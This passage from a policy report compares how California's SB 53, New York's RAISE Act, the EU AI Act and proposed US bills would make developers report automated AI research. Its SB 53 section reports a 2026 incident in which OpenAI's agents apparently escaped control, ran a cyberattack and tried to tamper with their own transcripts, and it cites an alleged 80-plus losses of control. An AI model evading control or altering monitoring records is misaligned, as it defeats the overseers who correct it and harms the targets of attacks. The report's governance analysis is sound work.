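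The Attorney General would also need to find out about a violation. SB 53 does not give Cal OES any power to inspect a developer's computers or test its models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation considers this a central weakness, and argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Charnock and colleagues agree that outsiders would find the reports hard to verify, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a published framework creates a written record that regulators can later use against the developer. This record is a better safeguard against false claims than against omissions, because regulators have no statement to check if a company never mentions a speed-up.

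Employees could fill some of that gap. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed it anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

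But covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the group, and according to the Assembly's analysis, contractors lost their protection. The first people to notice that a model was doing their research would include many who build models and do not manage these risks. California's general whistleblower law still protects them when they report a violation, but automating research is not a violation.

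IFP thinks SB 53's whistleblower protections could apply to automated research if an employee reasonably believes that it creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. That would help a safety researcher who saw a company remove human oversight from a dangerous project. An employee who only wanted to tell officials that the company's research was now moving ten times as fast would have a much weaker claim to protection.

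### The first year

Cal OES has set up the reporting mechanism the act requires, a secure online portal run by its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Developers can use the portal to file incident reports and summaries of internal risks, and members of the public can use it to report incidents. The filings are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how many have arrived or whether any discuss research automation.

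In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI's models evaded its control and carried out a cyberattack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. IFP agrees that the law would not have required OpenAI to disclose it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes both loss of control and cyberattacks, but there were no reports of deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

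The deception category makes this conclusion a little less certain. Chan and colleagues say that the agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which could count as deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. OpenAI was testing hacking ability at the time, and it is debatable whether that test was designed to provoke deception. The behavior would also have to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. One could argue that OpenAI had a duty to report, though the state evidently did not accept this.

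The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that Newsom should have gone with the original draft. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had previously opposed the law. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quoted OpenAI as saying the framework should "be amended to expand safeguards".

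The state then got information by other means. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then issued an investigative subpoena, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and thwarting his investigation by withholding details. The caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. A claim under the unfair competition law can rest on a breach of another statute, so the case could still involve SB 53.

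Bonta's complaint also says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If none of those episodes killed or injured anyone, SB 53's loss-of-control category did not cover them. The number is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the episodes may vary greatly in seriousness. But it suggests that a state can miss many losses of control when companies only have to report those that hurt someone. A speed-up in research is even easier to miss because it may not involve an accident.

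Hirst and Hossain reported in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office already planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws. These staff could help the office ask better questions, but SB 53 does not require companies to measure how far they have automated research.

### The case for a narrow law

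*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, makes a strong case for SB 53. Detailed rules may be wrong or out of date by the time they take effect, but waiting for certainty may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies know the most about their models, so they design their own safeguards and disclose their reasons, and the state can then check what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

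There is a good argument for starting with disclosure. SB 53 has made large developers' frameworks enforceable, extended them to internal use, and required regular private reports that companies previously had no general duty to send to California. The Legislature also took care not to burden smaller companies behind the frontier. The veto of SB 1047 suggests that a bill to regulate every effect of AI research might have had much less chance of becoming law.

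SB 53's provisions for verifying what developers report are less developed than its reporting requirements. California can compare a company's statements with its framework and investigate suspected violations, but the law does not provide for routine inspections. The Reason Foundation, which favors a narrow law, worries that the quarterly summaries will become a formality unless Cal OES analyzes them and shares what it learns. Ziosi and her co-authors say California still needs to strengthen independent assessment, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

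Cal OES probably could not add research automation as a reason to report by itself. SB 53 expressly authorizes it to write regulations only about equivalent federal rules, and the Department of Technology's annual recommendations cover which companies and models fall under the act, not what counts as catastrophic. Legislators would have to make the change, but they could build on California's existing portal, confidentiality rules and legal duty on large developers to file.

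## Do New York and the European Union require more?

New York's law closely follows California's. Developers must report the same incidents, but they have less time to do so, and the state office that receives the reports has some room to ask for more. The European Union (EU) asks directly about the automation of AI research. But the most detailed report it requires is due when a company places a model on the European market, and nobody has settled whether a model that the company only uses itself counts as placed on the market.

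### New York's shorter deadline

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025. She had negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed those on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced the RAISE Act's original text with one very similar to California's SB 53. The two laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident match California's almost word for word, so they too leave out a company's lead and a model that only speeds up research.

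New York's law applies only to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. If a company trained its best model in Texas and let only its staff in California use it, the company would probably not have to tell New York about that model.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer concludes that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which makes it harder to delay a report by keeping an investigation open. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

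Every three months, large developers must also send New York a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to announce one. New York's office may share both these summaries and incident reports with other government bodies. California's sharing clause doesn't cover the summaries, so New York has a clearer route for telling federal officials about automated research if a summary mentions it. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

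*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), a comparison of American and European rules, notes that New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protections. Those protections are narrow, but without them New York depends even more on what companies choose to write. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, and $3 million for each later one.

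### An office that can write rules

Under *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the act, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York from January unless it has filed a disclosure statement. The statement must name the company, its New York offices, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. The section doesn't require the company to pass a safety test or say which models it has. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

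The statements go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that hire in September. Large developers must share the cost of running DIGIT, which gives it a dedicated source of money. The office has opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The attorney general, Letitia James, announced her own AI enforcement unit on November 17.

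DIGIT's power to write rules could matter more for research automation than any duty the act lists. The act lets DIGIT consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would promote safety and transparency and fit the act's purpose. DIGIT might therefore be able to require a report when a model crosses a research automation threshold, without new legislation. Cal OES has no comparable power.

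The disclosure statement could also create something close to a duty to notify. DIGIT decides what information the statement must contain, and companies must renew it whenever that information materially changes. If DIGIT required companies to state how far they had automated their research, they would have to file again whenever that materially changed.

Developers could challenge either step in court. The act is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly, and the items it lists for the disclosure statement concern a company's identity and ownership. DIGIT could reasonably reply that lawmakers also wanted the government to be able to monitor new capabilities that might threaten the public. But a rule about models that might escape human control would be easier to defend than one about a company's competitive lead.

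### What the EU asks about a model

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or of learning that a model will reach it. Companies plan their training runs well ahead, so the Commission can hear about a model before it is finished. Neither state law requires notice that early. But developers would have to give this notice for every frontier model, and it is about the size of the training run, so it doesn't show whether the model can do a researcher's job.

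The act's other duties are broad, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out specific measures for meeting them. Signing is voluntary. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant here. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that did not sign must still obey the act, but they may show in other ways that they comply. The Commission's AI Office can inspect, restrict and fine them too.

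The safety chapter lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the sources of systemic risk. Signatories therefore have to test the models it covers for this ability, as the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes. Neither state requires developers to do this. However, the chapter sets no threshold for research automation and lets each signatory define its own risk tiers. It also treats the ability only as a possible source of systemic risk. The four systemic risks it specifies, which are also the categories in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A company could find that a model automates research very well and still conclude that the risk is acceptable because the model is obedient and secure.

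The AI Office would learn more from the model report, which a signatory must submit when it places a model on the market. Under Measure 7.1, the company must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Measure 7.3 also calls for a high-level description of how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so. If a company was using its models to build new ones and planned to continue, officials would learn this from a frank report. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no requirement this direct.

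A vague report might satisfy Measure 7.1, because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, it does not specify what information about internal models a company should disclose. A company could write that it uses the model for coding, experiments and testing, which is true of most frontier models by now, without saying whether its research is running slightly faster or five times as fast.

The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a material change in the model's capabilities has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Such a change can come from giving the model new tools or more computing power to run on. This duty suits automated research better than a report that companies file only at release, but the company itself judges whether an update is required.

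Signatories must also report serious incidents. The Code allows two days for a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A theft of model weights counts as a breach even if nobody is hurt, whereas the two states require a report only if somebody is hurt. Kwon and Casper add that the duty covers a model's whole life, including the time before release. The duty does not cover a model that makes research much faster without causing a serious incident.

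### Is a private model "on the market"?

The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which combines a model with the software, tools and permissions it needs to perform tasks. The act applies to companies that put a system into service, including for their own use in the EU. But the duties described above apply to models, and for general-purpose models the clause on the act's scope mentions only placing them on the market. A developer could conclude that it owes the AI Office no report on a model it uses only internally.

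Pistillo argues that most such models are covered anyway. A model can do little research until a company connects it to code, computers and data, which makes it part of a system. When the company gives that system to staff in the EU, it puts the system into service for its own use. Under Recital 97 of the act, a model that a company has built into its own system "should be considered to be placed on the market" once the system is in service. The duties for models would then apply, including the model report for companies that signed the Code. Pistillo adds that it would be strange for the act to apply to weak, specialized systems that a company uses internally but not to its most capable general-purpose models.

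Pistillo also considers a simpler argument, that a company places a model on the market by using it in its own business. The Commission's guidelines partly support this, since their examples of market placement include a model that a company uses for internal processes. He finds the argument less persuasive because it stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and removes most of the difference between that and "putting into service".

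Pistillo's main argument is vulnerable because it depends on a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law. A court may use a recital to interpret an article but not to contradict one, a limit that Pistillo applies to a different recital. The act's definition of a general-purpose model, in Article 3(63), excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A company could argue that this exclusion covers a private model that it uses only for AI research.

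Recital 97 also contains an exception, which Pistillo quotes in a footnote. The duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If a company uses a private model to build a successor that it sells, the private model seems essential to a product. A company that used each model only to build the next one, and sold none of them, would have a better claim to the exception, and its lead would also be the hardest for outsiders to see.

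Two further exemptions concern research. One, Article 2(8), excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this as covering the work that goes into a model, such as training, but not the work that the model does for its developer afterward. The two can overlap. Anthropic gave its staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during the late stages of training, and more staff used the model as time went on. A company could claim the exemption by describing months of a model's useful work as part of a test.

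Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. The act distinguishes this from product-oriented research but defines neither, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's law on chemicals. Under that law, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can run at factory scale. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately make deceptive to study deception, but not a system that improves the training of the company's next commercial model.

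He admits the comparison is imperfect. Some scientific projects, such as the particle collider at CERN, are enormous, and the EU's data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A developer could cite that law to argue for a broader exemption, but would still have to show that science was the model's sole purpose.

Pistillo makes most of the arguments against his view himself and cites no one who argues that the act excludes all internal use. The lawyers Patrick Van Eecke and Bartholomäus Regenhardt, whose 2024 commentary he quotes, come closest to that position. They write that it is difficult to tell when the act applies to research, and that a single project may have both scientific and practical uses. Developers have an interest in excluding internal use because they could then send fewer reports. Kwon and Casper share Pistillo's view,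 but they rely on an earlier version of his paper, so their agreement adds little independent support.

Pistillo's interpretation fits the law's purpose better than the alternative, because a model can pose a systemic risk before anyone sells it. But no court has ruled on this interpretation, so a government that relied on it for early notice would be taking a risk.

### What both sets of rules miss

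Kwon and Casper argue that American and European rules share an assumption from product law, that a company first develops something and then sells it. But an internal model may never have a clear moment of release. New York and California require a company to review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word, so the company decides when experiments have become extensive use.

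Companies can also change their internal models faster than they report on them. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February, with more training and new tools. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to trigger a new disclosure. New York's quarterly summary would eventually follow, but it would not have to include the underlying test results.

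Regulators also have trouble knowing what to ask about models that nobody outside the company has used. EU officials can request further documents, but they first need some reason to suspect that a particular model exists. DIGIT can use New York's register to find out which companies to contact, but not which models to ask about.

Kwon and Casper's conclusions about European law are hard to reconcile. They accept that building a model into an internal system usually counts as placing it on the market. Yet they conclude that for internal systems the AI Office would mainly receive a company's general safety framework, because the more detailed model reports are due only when a model is placed on the market. If the first point is right, a model report should be due as well. How much the AI Office learns about automated research depends largely on which of the two readings it enforces.

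### One private model under both laws

Suppose a company with offices in New York and Dublin has revenues above $500 million and has signed the Code. It trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, and in March it gives the model to researchers in both offices, who soon work five times as fast. The model behaves well and the company never releases it, but in December the company releases a successor that the model helped to build.

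| Event | New York | EU, on Pistillo's reading | EU, on the narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training passes the computing threshold | No notice about the model; the company must already have registered | Notice to the Commission within two weeks | No notice if the model is not meant for the market |
| Staff start using the model in March | A summary of any risk assessment, normally within three months | A model report, including the model's use in developing others | Nothing |
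| Research runs five times as fast | Nothing specific | An updated report, if the company judges the change material | Nothing |
| The company releases the successor in December | A public report on the successor | A model report on the successor | A model report on the successor |

New York would know the company's name and might receive a summary by June, but the company would not have to mention the speed-up in it. On Pistillo's reading, the AI Office would learn in March that the company was using the model to develop others. On the narrow reading, it might not learn of the model until December, from the report on its successor. By then the company would have been doing research at up to five times its old pace for nine months, which could equal almost four years of research at the old pace.

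The company could also avoid being covered under the wider reading by keeping the model and its output away from Dublin, since every version of Pistillo's argument requires some use in the EU. This would be a minor inconvenience for a developer with most of its researchers in California.

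## What would the proposals before the US Congress add?

A federal reporting duty could apply to a company even if it kept its best model out of a particular state. For about fifteen months, a presidential order required companies to report large training runs. Two bills from June 2026 would go further by requiring developers to report automated AI research, among other things, but their conditions would leave out important cases.

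### The 2023 order on large training runs

President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defense. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold California later chose. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

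Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, who owned and held them, and how the model performed in safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly and asking about plans for the following six months, but never finalized the rule. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

Because companies had to report their plans, officials could hear about a model before it existed. But the size of the training run triggered the duty to report, and the dangers the order listed were weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade human control. A company that used its model to make research five times as fast could have filed much the same report as one that used a similar model to answer customers' questions. An act of Congress would also be harder to undo than the order, which a new president could cancel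 with a signature.

### A bill that names research automation

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the House on June 25 as H.R. 9477. Moran's office said in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that one reason for the bill was that AI systems are becoming capable of accelerating their own development. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, became a cosponsor in August, according to the page *HR9477* on the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

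The fourth of the bill's seven categories of reportable activity covers research automation. A developer would have to report evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has shown that it can "materially accelerate or automate" work on advanced AI, including research, engineering and evaluation. The duty would apply only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

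Some of this wording is better than anything in the state laws or the companies' own frameworks. The developer has to report an ability, so an internal test result could be enough, without waiting months to see whether progress had sped up. The bill mentions shorter timelines for building more capable systems, but only as an example. It treats models on sale and models that a company keeps for its own staff the same way. However, the model must already have demonstrated the ability, so a company that expected its next model to automate its research would not have to report anything yet.

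The words "when unprompted" are the biggest problem. An AI model normally works only after someone gives it an instruction. If a manager tells a thousand agents to find a better training method and they find one, the agents were prompted, so on a literal reading the company has nothing to report. The clause would cover rarer cases, such as a model that redesigns the training method on its own initiative after a researcher asks it to fix a bug. Officials should hear about those cases too, but companies automate research mainly by telling models to do it. Even the research tasks that Claude leads at Anthropic start with an instruction.

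The bill's clauses on cyberattacks and weapons contain no such condition. A company would therefore have to report a model that could break into power stations when asked, but might not have to report one that could run a company's research when asked. Moran may have wanted to spare companies from reporting ordinary coding help. "Unprompted" could also mean without step-by-step guidance, which would cover an agent that is given a goal and delivers a finished experiment days later. Commerce could adopt that reading in the guidelines the bill requires, though a company could contest it. A safer remedy is the bill's seventh category, which lets the secretary of commerce add other capabilities by regulation if they relate to serious harm to national security or public safety.

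"Materially accelerate or automate" is a low threshold and includes no number. Either acceleration or automation is enough, so a model that automated a company's research would meet it even if progress had stayed on trend. "Materially" would exclude a model that only formats tables of results, but probably not one that writes most of a company's code, as Claude does at Anthropic. Most of today's frontier models would probably qualify if this were the only condition. Commerce might then receive similar reports about a model that made research a fifth faster and one that made it five times as fast.

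The condition about the developer's belief narrows the clause more. A company that automates research on speech recognition for call centers and sees no connection to security or public safety would not have to report, which seems right. But a company with a much more powerful model might also convince itself that the only effects would be commercial, or might never ask its staff to consider the question. The cyber and weapons clauses depend on what a model could do and have no separate test of what its developer believes about the consequences.

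OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would find it hard to deny holding such a belief, because their own safety frameworks already treat research automation as a serious danger. The clause also refers to serious "implications", whereas the cyber and weapons clauses refer to serious "risks". Implications can include advantages as well as dangers, so the word could cover a company's destabilizing lead even if its model was secure and obedient. California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk do not cover that case.

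### What would happen to a report under H.R. 9477

A developer would have to report to the secretary of commerce within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that something reportable has happened. The secretary would have to require faster reports where there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. A first report could be incomplete, because the bill provides for supplements as new facts emerge. The report would have to describe the capability and include when the developer discovered it and any known or suspected implications for national security or public safety. The secretary could require more, such as an estimate of the speed-up.

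If a report presented an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the secretary would have 48 hours after receiving it to inform ten members of Congress: four party leaders and the chairs of six committees, including both intelligence committees. A model that does good research without incident would rarely meet that condition. The bill also sets a 30-day limit for informing the same members, but that provision refers to supplemental reports, which may be a drafting error. As the text stands, Commerce might never have to tell Congress about an initial report on research automation. Commerce could share the report with other agencies, but the bill doesn't require it to inform the president.

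The secretary could impose a penalty of up to $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A company that reported 90 days late could therefore owe up to $180 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. Commerce could also issue subpoenas and inspect company records to check whether a developer had complied, which Cal OES cannot do under SB 53.

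None of this would take effect immediately, because Commerce would have 180 days to write regulations defining which models and developers are covered, based on capabilities or other criteria. The criteria would not have to include revenue, so the department could cover companies that sell little or nothing, which California exempts. But it would have to write the criteria carefully to cover secret models, since it could hardly designate those by name.

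### Military contractors

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, S. 4656, on June 2. It would add a reporting clause to the contracts of companies that supply frontier models to the Defense Department. Reportable incidents would include "materially concerning model behavior", and the bill lists automated research toward increasingly powerful AI systems as an example.

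A contractor would have seven days to report such behavior to the under secretary for research and engineering, starting when it discovered something that the Defense Department's guidance specified or that a reasonable person would consider likely to be material. This test is stricter than the one in H.R. 9477, because a company would not be excused for sincerely failing to see the significance of its own results. The duty would also apply whether or not the model acted unprompted. The department would then pass the report to several offices, including US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency's AI security center, and would have seven days to notify the armed services committees of both houses. Congress could therefore hear about automated research within two weeks of its discovery.

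The clause would cover any model the contractor develops, whether or not the military uses it. If a company sold the Pentagon an older model and kept a better one for its researchers, it would have to report on the better one too. A company with no defense contract would not have to report anything, no matter how fast its research advanced.

A contractor also would not have to report behavior that it had "previously disclosed" to the department. Suppose a contractor reports in March that its model has begun to automate research, and by September the model has taken over most of the work. The contractor could argue that it had already disclosed the behavior. The department could prevent this by specifying in its guidance, due 90 days after the bill became law, that a large increase in a disclosed behavior counts as new behavior.

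### Three broader bills

By early December, Congress also had three proposals for regulating frontier AI more widely. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. The proposals' sponsors have thought less about what a company should have to report when its research speeds up.

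Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced *The FRONTIER Act* in July. It defines a critical safety incident in almost the same four ways as California does, but the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control of a model would count even if no one was injured. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, according to the LessWrong commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. The reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security.

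The change would matter for an episode like the Hugging Face break-in, which California decided did not have to be reported under SB 53. It would matter much less for research automation, which by itself would still fit none of the four definitions. Trahan's office writes in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) that developers would also have to publish frameworks covering their decisions about internal use. A company might describe there how it would deal with research automation, but that would not tell the government that the automation had happened. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined her on the new version.

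Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The government would therefore learn about each model before the public could use it, but it might learn nothing about a model that a company never applied to release.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on November 19, would deal with internal models much more directly. The bill would make incident reporting mandatory, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Jacobs's office, but the release gives no triggers or deadlines. Hashim and colleagues add that government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal as well as public use. Officials could then discover research automation without relying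 on a company's notice. The draft is also the only one of the three to address the pace of AI research directly, through powers to limit it.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after passage, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed it in early 2027, the evaluators might not start work until the second half of 2028, after OpenAI's target date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

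### Two blueprints for federal law

The most detailed plan for reporting research automation is in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It borrows from the rules for companies listed on US stock exchanges, which must report to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter and file a separate notice soon after certain major events. An AI developer would file a confidential quarterly report on how far it had automated its research. It would also have to file a notice within four business days of discovering a material change between reports.

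The quarterly reports would center on figures an auditor could check, especially the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work in each of four categories. Companies could add estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the models had replaced. They would also have to report what share of the models' output people reviewed, and whether the reviewers had enough time and information to catch problems. The public would see summaries only for work on safety, evaluation and oversight, plus a periodic government report combining the companies' data.

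Suppose a company raises the share of its research computing that runs without direct human involvement from 10% to 40% in a month. Under ARI's plan this would almost certainly be a material change, so the government would hear about it within days. Under H.R. 9477 the company might report nothing, because its staff had told the models what to do. The figure has limits, since a company could use 40% of its research computing on automated researchers that achieved very little. But a series of such figures would let officials see a trend and compare companies that now use different thresholds.

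ARI would cover any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI in the past year. This test would not depend on sales either. ARI also wants automated research to be one of five subjects that every safety framework must address, and each framework would have to state when the company will notify federal authorities. A company could therefore have both a regular duty to report and its own threshold for notifying authorities.

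OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law in June 2026. In September, the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the blueprint calls for independent assessments, clear rules for reporting incidents and "shared measures for tracking progress toward recursive self-improvement". Shared measures would make companies' reports much easier to compare. However, Lehane's summary does not specify a level of progress at which a company would have to notify the government, and he wrote that OpenAI was still working out which incidents federal rules should cover.

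The table compares the measures, with the revoked order for reference.

| Measure | What would trigger a report | Recipient | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Training, or planning to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Commerce Department | Ongoing; quarterly under a proposed rule | Revoked January 2025 |
| H.R. 9477 | Unprompted ability to speed up or automate AI research, with serious implications | Secretary of commerce | 7 days | Introduced; sent to a House committee |
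| S. 4656 | Materially concerning automated AI research by a military contractor's model | Defense Department | 7 days | Introduced; sent to a Senate committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Critical safety incidents; research automation not listed (July text) | New under secretary of commerce | 72 hours (July text) | Revised by Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | A developer's wish to release an advanced model | New regulator in Commerce | Before release | Introduced |
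| SAFE AI Act | Safety incidents, not yet specified | New regulator in Commerce | Not yet specified | Discussion draft |
| ARI blueprint | The state of research automation, and any material change | Federal regulator | Quarterly; 4 business days for a change | Proposal only |
| OpenAI blueprint | Serious incidents, still to be defined | Federal government | Not yet specified | Proposal only |

Congress has enacted none of these measures. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bills it has not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

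### Burden and vagueness

A large developer could have to report the same facts several times. If H.R. 9477 and S. 4656 both became law, a military contractor might have to describe the same model to the Commerce Department, the Pentagon, California and New York, each with its own deadline. H.R. 9477 would require Commerce to minimize duplication and undue burden, but it doesn't let a federal report replace a state one. ARI's blueprint would allow this if the federal duty covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well. Lehane wants federal rules to apply only to a few well-resourced laboratories, and ARI's criteria would have a similar effect.

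For research automation in particular, the burden on companies looks small, because OpenAI and Anthropic already measure how much of their research is done by AI and have both published some of the results. The burden on the government could be heavier. If every model that "materially" helps with engineering led to a report, officials would have to find the few important reports among many routine ones.

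Some members of the House prefer a voluntary approach. According to House Science Committee Republicans in *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a voluntary program to collect reports of AI flaws and failures. Companies might be more candid with an agency that cannot punish them. But a model's ability to do research extremely well is not a flaw, and a company with a large lead would have good reasons not to disclose it voluntarily.

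The objection that the terms are vague is more serious. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, raised it about OpenAI's blueprint. Its marked-up copy of the blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with the language of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. The terms in H.R. 9477 are at least as vague, and people have much less experience of automated research than of cyberattacks.

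Both June bills leave the details to regulators. Commerce would have to describe clearly what companies must report, and the Pentagon would have to give examples. That is probably right, since any number Congress wrote into law could be out of date within a year. But the cyber law also left its definitions to regulators, and if Commerce missed its 180-day deadline by as much as that law's example suggests, companies might not know what to report until after 2030. ARI's plan is less vulnerable to such delays because a quarterly report would be due whether or not anyone had agreed on what counts as a threshold. The plan also requires notice of a "material change", and that term would still need a definition.

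### Whether federal law should replace state law

In June, Obernolte and Trahan released the draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act. It would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said it did not justify overriding the states, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

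The July version still overrode state laws that imposed new duties on developers in areas such as transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. Obernolte's office argued in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026) that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Companies have a fair complaint, because different definitions and deadlines in dozens of states would add paperwork without necessarily giving anyone more information. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups replied in a letter to Senate leaders that Congress should set a strong minimum and let states go further. They also argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding safety standards.

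The opponents of pre-emption have won for now, since none of the three broader bills in December would override stronger state laws. The July version could have seriously weakened reporting on research automation, because it did not require developers to report that they had automated their research and would probably have stopped New York's DIGIT office from requiring this under its power to add reporting duties.

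## How would anyone know that a threshold had been crossed, and what should the notice say?

A duty to notify needs an event from which to count the deadline. A theft or an escape happens on a particular day, but a company automates its research one task at a time. The date it crosses a research automation threshold therefore depends partly on what the threshold measures and where it is set.

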